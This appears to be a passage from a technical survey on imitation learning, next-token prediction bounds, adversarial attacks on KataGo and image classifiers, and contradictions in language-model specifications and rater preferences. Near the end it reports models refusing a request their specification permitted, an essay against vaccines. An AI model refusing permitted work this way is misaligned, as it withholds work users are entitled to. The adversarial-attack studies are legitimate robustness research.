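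4. The learner adds these labels to all its earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

After N rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in testing.

The proof treats DAgger as an online learner that chooses a policy πᵢ in round i. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the error of a policy π in the situations that πᵢ reaches. The average error of the N policies in their own situations is then

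$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)=\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N,\qquad \varepsilon_N=\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi),$$

where γ_N is the regret per round. At least one of the N policies is no worse than the average, so its error in the situations it reaches itself is at most ε_N + γ_N. (Letting the expert take over adds another term, which also vanishes if the expert does so less and less often.)

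The regret term γ_N shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The other term, ε_N, is the best-in-class error, and more rounds of correction won't necessarily reduce it. If it stays at 1%, the guarantee allows ten errors in every 1,000-step run. ε_N can also be higher than the best policy's error on the expert's path, because it is measured on the situations that the learner's own policies reached.

In DAgger, the current policy determines the next inputs, much as the tester chose inputs after seeing the deployed threshold. The learner facing the tester had high regret. Ross and colleagues avoid this by using a *strongly convex* loss, such as squared error with a penalty on large weights. With such a loss, one more round of data moves the best policy only slightly, so a learner that always switches to the best policy so far has low regret.

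In one experiment, a linear rule steered a kart in a racing game based on a small image of the track. Behavior cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off the track. A linear rule is unlikely to match a person's steering exactly, but it only had to be close enough to keep the kart on the track.

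In another experiment, the expert was a planning program that read the internal state of *Super Mario Bros.* and simulated the future, while the learner saw only features of the screen. With behavior cloning, Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. The best version of DAgger learned to get unstuck and covered about 3,030 units per stage, where stages were 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The experiment does not show how much of the shortfall came from the policy class and how much from limited training.

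### Next-token prediction as imitation

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in existing texts. This is behavior cloning, where the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whatever process produced the texts. Training minimizes the log loss. When the model writes on its own, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so an early mistake can lead to others.

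The expert here is a probability distribution over texts. *Hellinger distance* measures how far the model's distribution Q is from the expert's distribution P. Its square is

$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_{x}\Big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\Big)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no text in common. If a grader scores texts from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most D below the expert's. A squared distance of 0.001 therefore costs at most 0.032 points.

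Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyze the realizable case, in which the class contains the expert. With n training texts and a class of |Π| models, log-loss training finds a model for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D^2\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a million models and 10,000 texts, the bound is about 0.0034 with 95% confidence. A million texts lower it to 0.000034. The length of the texts does not appear, so the bound is the same for ten tokens as for 10,000. (This assumes that the number of models doesn't grow with the length, which is reasonable if the same network predicts every token.)

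Errors don't compound here because the log losses of the tokens add up to the log loss of the whole text, so training fits whole texts. If an expert always writes the same text for a given prompt, the model and the expert are equally likely to disagree somewhere in a text whichever of them writes it, because the text is identical up to their first disagreement. A model that rarely disagrees with the expert on the expert's texts will therefore rarely disagree with it when writing its own.

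Foster and colleagues also prove that when the class contains the expert, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot do better in general. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested this on number puzzles and math problems. They made each expert by further training the student's starting model, so the student could represent it. Students trained on such an expert's answers matched it, and interaction added nothing. On grade-school math problems, a student trained on the answers of a much stronger model fell well short of that model.

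### How the log loss can favor the worse model

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study models that cannot represent the expert. They look for guarantees of the form

$$D^2(\text{learned model},\text{expert})\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(\pi,\text{expert})+\text{a term that vanishes with more data}.$$

The number C is the *approximation ratio*. If C is 1, the learned model is as close to the expert as any model in the class. For next-token prediction with the log loss, C can grow in proportion to H, the number of tokens in a text. If the best model in the class has a squared error of ε², the learned model can then have an error of order ε²H.

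A simplified version of their example has texts of 1,000 tokens, each of which is *a* or *b*. For one prompt in 2,000, the expert writes only *b*'s, and for all other prompts only *a*'s. The class contains two models:

- Model A is always right on the common prompts. On the rare ones, it chooses every token by a fair coin toss.
- Model B is always right on the rare prompts. On the common ones, it has a 20% chance of starting with *b*, and every later token is *a*.

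Model A writes a wrong text for one prompt in 2,000, and its squared distance from the expert is 0.001. Model B writes a wrong text for about one prompt in five, and its squared distance is 0.21, but next-token prediction selects it because its average loss is lower. Model A gives each token of a rare text a probability of one half, so it loses 1,000 bits on that text, or an average of 0.5 bits over all texts. Model B loses 0.32 bits on each common text and nothing on the rare ones.

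More data would not change the choice, because model B really does have the lower log loss. A Bayesian predictor would also end up with nearly all its weight on B.

Model A's loss on a rare text is proportional to the length of the text, although a text can't be more than completely wrong. If model B's chance of a wrong first token varies, the longer the texts are, the worse B can be and still have the lower log loss:

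| Tokens per text | Model A's squared distance | Model A's average log loss, in bits | Squared distance at which model B's log loss is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0035 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the ratio is never much worse than H log W, provided that the expert never assigns a token more than W times the probability that a model in the class assigns it. In the example, W is 2. Without such a limit, a good model may assign zero probability to something that the expert occasionally writes. A single such text makes the model's log loss infinite, so no finite bound on the ratio holds.

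*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments in which the learner sees only part of its situation. The results suggest that behavior cloning's errors may grow with the length of a run because of misspecification, more than a shortage of data.

### Comparing whole texts

The data in the example are enough to identify model A as the better one. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a method from statistics, the *ρ-estimator*, avoids the growth with H. It compares models in pairs. If r is the probability that one model gives to a whole text, divided by the probability that its rival gives to the same text, the first model's penalty is

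$$\tau(r)=\frac{1-\sqrt r}{1+\sqrt r},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. On a rare text, model A's penalty relative to B is almost exactly 1, which averages 0.0005 over all texts. Model B's penalty relative to A is 0.056 on every common text, so the method selects A.

The ρ-estimator's approximation ratio is at most a constant, however long the texts are. The proof gives 68, which is probably far from the best possible. But the method has to find the model with the best worst-case result when compared with each other model in the class. This is easy with two models but impractical when the class includes every setting of a large neural network's parameters.

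Replacing the log loss with another loss that is still added up token by token would be more convenient, and it can keep the total error to about Hε². The best model's next-token error at each position is at most of the order of its whole-text error, ε², so a method that fits every position separately can achieve this bound. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective of this kind guarantees a ratio of lower order than H, even with unlimited data.

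That theorem has two limitations. It concerns classes that can choose a separate rule for each position, whereas language models use the same weights at every position. The best squared distance in its construction is only 2⁻ᴴ, so the error remains negligible even when multiplied by H. The example with models A and B has neither limitation, but it applies only to the log loss.

### Fast algorithms for linear models

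Rohatgi and colleagues study whether a fast algorithm that isn't based on a sum over tokens could do better for *autoregressive linear models*. In these models, a fixed function turns the text so far and a possible next token into a list of numbers. The model multiplies each number by a weight, and the sum of the results determines the token's probability. This resembles a language model in which training can change only the last layer.

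- A fast algorithm achieves a ratio of order H. It trains several models with the log loss on separate parts of the data, then uses the ρ-estimator to choose among those few.
- No fast algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio, or even one that grows like a power of log H, if a common assumption in cryptography holds. The assumption concerns a hidden set of bits. Each example reveals whether the number of 1s in the set is odd or even, but some examples are wrong, and the assumption is that no fast program can learn from them.
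- If there are only two possible tokens, an algorithm that learns the text in chunks of K tokens achieves a ratio of order H/K. For 1,000 tokens and chunks of ten, that is about 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The computing time rises very steeply with K.

These results don't settle whether a fast algorithm can achieve a ratio of, say, √H. The impossibility result also doesn't cover learners that can see the expert's probability for each token, which a developer has when training a small model to imitate a large one.

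### Letting the student write

A method called *on-policy distillation* uses those probabilities. The student model writes an answer, and the developer looks up the probability that the expert model assigns to it. As in DAgger, the learner gets feedback on its own actions.

Zhang and colleagues prove that getting the expert's probabilities for the student's own answers can help a student that cannot represent its expert, even when each answer is a single step and errors cannot compound. Suppose the expert nearly always solves a problem in a way the student cannot, and only one demonstration in 1,000 shows a correct solution that the student could produce. A student that learns only from demonstrations may then need about 1,000 times as many, whereas one that writes its own answers can try the solutions it is able to produce and get the expert's probability for each.

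Interaction works only if the expert's preferences are a good guide for that particular student. In one of their examples, an answer is a point in the plane and is correct if its height is at least zero. The expert's answers scatter around the point (−2, 2), and the student's answers scatter just as widely around a center that training chooses:

- If the center must lie on the vertical line through zero, the closest imitation of the expert is centered at (0, 2), and 97.7% of its answers are correct.
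- If the center must lie on the diagonal where both coordinates are equal, the closest imitation is centered at (0, 0), and only half of its answers are correct. The same class contains a policy centered at (3, 3), which would be right 99.9% of the time.

In the second case, the student gives up height to get closer to the expert horizontally, which has no effect on correctness.

The choice of expert also mattered in the experiments with language models. The same student started at 25.0% on competition mathematics and reached 32.8% with one expert, but only 27.1% with another of similar size.

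Noise can be another reason for interaction. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that if an expert's actions are randomly corrupted, any method that learns only from recordings can need data that grows exponentially with the length of a run. If 1% of actions are corrupted, only about one in 23,000 recordings of 1,000 steps has no corrupted actions.

Fast interactive methods also exist for misspecified classes, where no policy matches the expert, but they need further assumptions. According to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), the GUITAR algorithm requires a structural condition on the problem and the ability to start runs from situations that the expert visited. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lets the imitator halt in unfamiliar conditions. The method's guarantee worsens gradually as the best policy in the class becomes more likely to depart from the expert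 at least once in a run.

### Assuming a simple standard of correctness

A student can differ greatly from its expert and still be almost as useful. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with a much smaller model trained on its answers. On competition problems, the answer lengths alone showed that the two models' output distributions were at least 30% apart in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Their accuracy differed by only about 5.5 percentage points.

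In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore drop the assumption that the class contains the demonstrator. Each of their hypotheses specifies which answers to a question are correct. They assume that one of these hypotheses is right and that every demonstration is a correct answer, but they assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. The learner succeeds if it gives any correct answer to a new question.

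This assumption is weaker because one rule is compatible with many demonstrators. Suppose there are 100 questions with ten correct answers each, and for each question a demonstrator chooses evenly among some set of those answers. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible demonstrators of this kind, and a class that had to contain the actual one would need to include them all.

Under this assumption, choosing the model that gives the demonstrations the highest probability can fail even when there are only two possible rules. Suppose one rule accepts only the answer 0, the other accepts 0 and 1, and the first is correct. Every demonstration is 0, which fits both rules. Some of the models with the highest likelihood answer 1 on every new question, and more demonstrations won't rule them out. A learner could instead answer 0, which is correct under both rules.

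The problem remains even if every model in the class chooses evenly among all the answers its rule accepts. Suppose there is only one question, the right rule accepts 11 answers to it, and a wrong rule accepts 10, only one of which is correct. If the demonstrator always gives that correct answer, the wrong rule's model assigns it a probability of 1/10, while the right rule's model assigns it 1/11. The learner therefore selects the wrong rule, and 90% of its answers are wrong.

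Joshi and colleagues construct a learner for which the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. An argument much like the one for halving shows why so few can be enough:

- Give every rule a weight of 1.
- Answer each question with the answer whose supporting rules have the most total weight.
- When the demonstration arrives, remove every rule that rejects it. Double the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

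The total weight never rises. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, so the rules that accept only the learner's answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the demonstrated one. The learner removes the rules that accept only its own answer and doubles the weight of those that accept only the demonstrated one. The right rule is never removed, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes it weighs 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the number of rules. With 1,000 rules, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, as in halving, although it is never told whether its own answers were right.

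The class no longer has to contain the expert's style, but it must still contain the standard of correctness, and the demonstrations must be correct. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, Joshi and colleagues guarantee an error rate of at most 1.5 times the demonstrator's, plus a term that vanishes with more data. An expert who is wrong 2% of the time could leave the learner wrong 3% of the time. The bound on the number of demonstrations does not limit computing time, which could be enormous if the learner has to consult every rule about every possible answer.

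When there are infinitely many possible rules, demonstrations can be much less informative than a checker that tells the learner whether a proposed answer is correct. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. One rule accepts 2 and 3 on every question. Every other rule accepts 1 on every question, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. A learner with a checker only needs to try 1 once. If 1 is correct, it is correct on every question, and if not, 2 is correct on every question. But if the demonstrator never answers 1, the learner cannot tell which kind of rule is right, however many demonstrations it sees.

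Even when demonstrations are enough, the learner may need a very large number of them. If each question has at most ℓ correct answers, reaching an error rate of ε can require on the order of 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations. For an error rate of 1% and three correct answers, that is about a million, ignoring constants. If the learner saw all the correct answers to each training question, about 100 questions would be enough.

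Hanneke and colleagues also find that some classes are learnable from demonstrations in the realizable setting but not in the agnostic one. If each training question came with all its correct answers, every class learnable in one setting would be learnable in the other.

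## Go programs and image classifiers retrained on their own failures

Neural networks play Go far better than people and classify ordinary photographs about as well as people do. Attackers can still make both kinds of network fail on inputs that a person would handle easily. Developers have retrained the networks on those failures, but new attacks have kept succeeding. A hypothesis class that lacks the target would produce this pattern, but so would several other causes.

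### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's groups of stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, an open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It learns mostly by playing against itself. Its strength grows with the number of *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

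*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker trained only to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network. It won 97% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, although human amateurs can beat it.

The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. A human player would capture the small group inside before the ring was in danger. Searching longer helped only a little, and with ten million visits per move KataGo still lost 72% of the games.

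The hypothesis class here is the set of Go programs made by combining the search with every possible setting of the network's weights. The target is play free of game-losing blunders that an ordinary human would avoid. A correction adds positions or games from an attack to the training data. The regret theorems don't guarantee that this procedure will have low regret, because they assume a learner that can consult its whole class, but neural network training adjusts one set of weights step by step and may miss better ones.

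### Three defenses

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new attackers against each defended program.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first one. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker. But after further training, that attacker won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version, and later attackers did even better. The one that beat the May 2024 version needed only 293 GPU-days of training beyond the 2023 attacker it started from. In the meantime, KataGo had trained for about 15,600 GPU-days, mostly on ordinary games.

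One attacker exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, which a human would not have done. KataGo apparently gave them up to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position blocked the recapture.

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and repair:

1. They retrained KataGo, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against that attacker stopped improving.
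2. They trained the attacker further against the new version.

With enough search, each new version soon won over 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, and it usually also beat all the earlier attackers. The repairs therefore lasted, unlike those of the learner that alternated between thresholds 12 and 14. But the ninth attacker still won 59% of its games against the final version. The attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, though these changes make little difference to a human defender. Retraining also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The program from before the nine rounds beat the final version in 66% of games.

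The third defense changed the hypothesis class. KataGo's network was *convolutional*, so each layer mainly combined information from neighboring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players, but a retrained attacker beat it with another ring.

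| Program attacked | Attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, added positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
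| The same | The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| The same | The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| The same | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the attacker's total includes training the original attacker. Adapting that attacker to the transformer took about 409 GPU-days.

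The defenses did make some attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of its games when the program used 4,096 visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* had suggested that much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. By May 2024 KataGo had received over twice as much of it as in May 2023, and an attacker with 9% of KataGo's compute still won most games.

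### Go programs since 2024

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers did better against the original attacker. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained this network and a purely convolutional one on the same million human games. Each then played 720 games against the attacker from openings that already contained a ring. The attacker succeeded in 70% of the games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The training data were the same, so the difference must come from the architecture. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network, and KataGo had also learned to beat the old one.

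Tseng and colleagues had also suggested training against a population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this approach in another two-player game. Most of the resulting programs were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a newly trained attacker eventually beat each of them more than half the time.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, said in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still called the underlying problem unsolved. A group in Go is safe if it has two *eyes*, enclosed empty points that the opponent can't fill. Whether an eye is real usually depends on who controls the four points diagonal to it, but this rule of thumb fails for a group that loops back on itself. Loops are rare in KataGo's practice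 games, so the network applies the usual pattern to them. Human players generally understand the exception after a few examples.

KataGo moved to transformer networks between July and September 2026. Its announcements describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, but report no tests against ring attacks.

### Image classifiers trained on worst-case changes

For image classifiers, the attacker makes a small change to a picture. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, the attacker may change each color value by at most 8/255 of its full range. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

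*Adversarial training* applies the corrections during training. For each image, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that causes the largest loss L, and the developer adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here x is the image, y is its label and f is the network. The attacker typically takes ten steps in the direction that increases the loss, so each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

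In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used this method to reach a robust accuracy of 73.71%, up from a previous record of about 71%. Their classifier was right on 93.68% of unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifiers are almost always right. They trained it on 500 million images, most of them made by a generative model.

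They also trained many smaller networks to predict what more resources would achieve. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, their formula for the loss is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow, but E doesn't change with either. B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial images are. The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited resources and perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

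*VanillaBench* (2026) compares published models, and their robust accuracy is still far from 90%. The robust CIFAR-10 classifiers score between 27% and 64%, below the 2024 result. The best score on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, is also 64%, with changes of at most 4/255. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, every robust model was less accurate than an ordinary network of the same design, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points where the designs matched directly.

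### Images with no agreed label

Part of the missing accuracy comes from the test itself. Three members of Bartoldson's team labeled the 2,629 altered images, out of 10,000, that had fooled the best classifier. On average, they chose the original label for about 64% of them. Assuming they would have labeled all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

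The team judged 727 of the images invalid because fewer than two of the four viewers gave the original label and no human gave it with high confidence. About 39% of these were deceptive, meaning the classifier and most of the humans gave the same wrong answer. In the others, no object was clearly visible.

If half of all viewers see a deer in an image and half see a horse, any classifier disagrees with half of them, whatever hypothesis class it comes from. On a deceptive image, most viewers agree, but their answer counts as a mistake on the test. A classifier that always answered as people do would therefore fail on most of the 727 images, and its robust accuracy on this set would be about 93%. The exact figure is uncertain because three people are a small sample and an attack on another classifier would produce different images.

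### Whether a robust classifier exists

Among all possible functions, some classifier can still pass the test perfectly. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves this for any two classes of images that are at least 2r apart, if the attacker can move an image by less than r. For classes X⁺ and X⁻, let

$$f(x)=\frac{\operatorname{dist}(x,X^-)-\operatorname{dist}(x,X^+)}{2r}$$

and answer + when f is positive. On an original image from X⁺, the distance to X⁺ is zero and the distance to X⁻ is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Moving the image by δ changes each distance by at most δ, and therefore changes f by at most δ/r. A change smaller than r can't bring f down to zero. The paper also found that the classes in standard image collections are further apart than the usual attacks require.

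This is consistent with the human study because the function f recovers an altered image's original label, while a person reports what the image now shows. The function assigns the label of the nearest class of originals, so it would call a picture a horse even after the attack had made it look like a bird to everyone. When the target is what people see, the invalid images set a limit that no hypothesis class can overcome.

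The proof also assumes that f can use every image in both classes. A developer has only a sample, and comparing a new photograph with the nearest stored one is a poor way to recognize a cat. The proof does not show whether a network of practical size can compute a robust rule.

### How many parameters robustness requires

Some theorems measure robustness by the *Lipschitz constant*, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that for many kinds of data, fitting the examples smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as fitting them at all, where d is the number of values in each input. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the result as

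$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, for n examples and p parameters. To halve the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, a developer needs four times as many parameters.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 150 million. The largest network behind Bartoldson's formula had 316 million parameters. But for the 500 million images used to train the best classifier, nd is about 1.5 trillion.

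The theorem applies when the labels contain random errors and the network fits the labels more closely than the true rule would, by a margin of ε. Much of the network size it requires is for memorizing those errors smoothly. If the labels follow a simple rule without errors, a small network may fit them all and still be smooth, so the theorem does not show that the classifier was thousands of times too small.

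In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) prove a weaker bound for arbitrary data in a bounded space, and another bound, of order n^(1/d), that holds for every function. If the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with d, they can lie so close together that no smooth function fits them. For 500 million images with 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is only about 1.007, so this bound doesn't rule out a robust image classifier.

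Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a network of moderate size can be robust on all its training examples even when no network of that size is robust on new ones. For some problems with well-separated classes, robustness on new examples requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the input dimension d. A developer who keeps patching a smaller network could therefore repair every reported failure and still keep finding new ones, even though a robust function exists.

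If the images vary in only k independent ways, a network of size exponential in k is enough. The difference could be enormous. For illustration, 2²⁰ is about a million, while 2³⁰⁷² has 925 digits. Nobody knows the right k for photographs, so we can't tell from the theorem whether today's networks are large enough.

### Rival explanations for endless retraining

If no hypothesis in the class fit the target, retraining would never end, but repeated retraining doesn't prove that no hypothesis fits. The perceptron can need 280 trillion corrections on data that a line separates perfectly, far more than the nine rounds of retraining on KataGo.

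The attackers also train against a frozen copy of the program, so they choose their moves after seeing its complete rule. This advantage can cause endless failures even in the realizable setting. In the example with one special input among infinitely many, an adversary with this advantage made a deterministic proper learner err in every round, although the class contained the target. Go has only finitely many positions, but there are around 10¹⁷⁰ of them, too many for the limit to matter in practice.

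Four other explanations can be tested by experiment:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too little data | The network handles the failures it has trained on but not new ones, and more varied examples reduce the new failures without a change of network |
| A poor search for weights | A different training method finds better weights for the same network from the same data |
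| A network too small | New failures level off however much data the developer adds, and a larger network lowers that level |
| An ill-defined target | People who label the failures independently, with plenty of time, disagree |

A larger network may also do better just because it is easier to train. To check, the developer could train the small network to copy the large one. If the copy is equally robust, the small network's class contains a good rule that the earlier search missed. If the copy fails, the search may have missed a good rule again. Proving that no setting of the weights works requires an argument about the whole class, like the one that ruled out every program of the form ax + by + c.

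In Go, the target is well defined, because people know how to answer these attacks. Each retrained version beat the attackers it had trained on but lost to new variants. This result and Wu's account are both consistent with a shortage of varied data. However, Li, Jin and colleagues would predict the same result for a network that is too small, and Tseng and colleagues did not vary the network's size and the amount of data separately. The mixed network's success against the original attacker suggests that the architecture also matters.

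For images, Bartoldson's formula separates the effects of network size and data. One version predicts a loss of 0.53 with perfectly realistic images and 10²⁵ operations. Of that loss, 0.48 is the term E, which neither a larger network nor more data can remove. An ill-defined target would contribute to E, but so would a weakness in the training method, since the study trained every network the same way. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) describes such a weakness, in which training favors simple features and can neglect the more complex ones that robustness requires. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) instead emphasizes the amount of training data, because robust classifiers that fit their training examples often do badly on new ones.

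The invalid images account for 727 of the best classifier's 2,629 failures, or 28%, so most of its failures were on pictures that people could still recognize. On the remaining test images, its robust accuracy was 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for the humans. This comparison is possible because people can usually name the animal in a photograph, whereas they often disagree about what a language model should have answered.

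## Whether language models can represent and reach the behavior intended for them

The behavior that developers intend for a language model is a target: for each input, it determines which answers are acceptable. Whether corrections toward that target can end depends on three questions:

1. Is the intended behavior consistent, so that every input has at least one acceptable answer?
2. Can some setting of the model's weights give an acceptable answer to every input?
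3. Does training find such a setting?

If the requirements conflict, the developer has to revise them, because no model could meet them all. If they are consistent but the network can't represent behavior that meets them, the developer needs a different network. If suitable parameters exist but training doesn't find them, the developer can keep the network and change the data or the training method.

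### Conflicts inside written specifications

Some developers write down the behavior they intend. OpenAI's Model Spec combines general principles with specific rules and examples. It is contradictory if, for some request, every possible answer breaks one of its principles or rules.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such requests. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, and had language models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. This produced more than 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of them clearly distinct. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

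Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favored each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. On more than 70,000 requests, the scores differed strongly across most of the models.

Models from different companies follow different specifications, so their disagreement doesn't reveal a contradiction. The team therefore checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time, with three language models voting on whether each answer complied. All five answers failed on 1.1% of a random sample of requests. That share was 9.7% for the requests where the five models disagreed most and 0.7% for those where they disagreed least.

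If five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that passes. For example, some requests were for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Refusing broke the principle "assume best intentions", and answering broke the safety rules.

Five failed answers don't prove that a sixth would fail. A program synthesizer can report that a problem is unrealizable only after excluding every program, and nobody has excluded every answer here. The judges were also unreliable. Any two agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, and one flagged 48% of answers while the others flagged about 36%. In one case, a model wrote a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent wanted. One judge accepted it because nothing in it was false, and another rejected it because of the omissions. A strict reading of a vague rule can create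 a contradiction that a lenient reading would avoid.

In another example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The study counts this as a violation because the Model Spec required models to present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum. If the study is right, a compliant answer exists, and the fault lies more with the models' training than with the specification.

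A developer can often repair a contradiction by deciding which principle takes priority. But every such decision changes the target, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec "an evolving document". An answer that was correct under one version may be a mistake under the next. Suppose a learner makes at most nine mistakes under any single version and knows when a new version takes effect. It can start afresh each time, so it may make up to 90 mistakes over ten versions, and it is certain to stop making mistakes only if the revisions stop.

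### Disagreement among raters

Much of what a model learns about good answers comes from people who compare or rate them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections in which several people had judged the same pairs of answers. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, not counting pairs on which everyone was close to indifferent. More than three quarters of these disagreements involved matters such as the length or complexity of an answer, or a request that people could reasonably read in two ways, rather than slips by the raters.

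OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to requests on which people's values differ. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants' rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that applied the Model Spec. OpenAI also acknowledged that no single default would satisfy everyone on some disagreements.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that participants wrote to describe what they wanted from each answer. Each request has about 15 criteria, and for many requests no answer could meet them all. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to exclude religious commentary and another was to include Islamic context. The team also made a shorter list for each request, of at most four compatible criteria. The short lists give a consistent target, but they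 often reflect the dominant views among the participants.

People also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In the PRISM dataset, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of these cases. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

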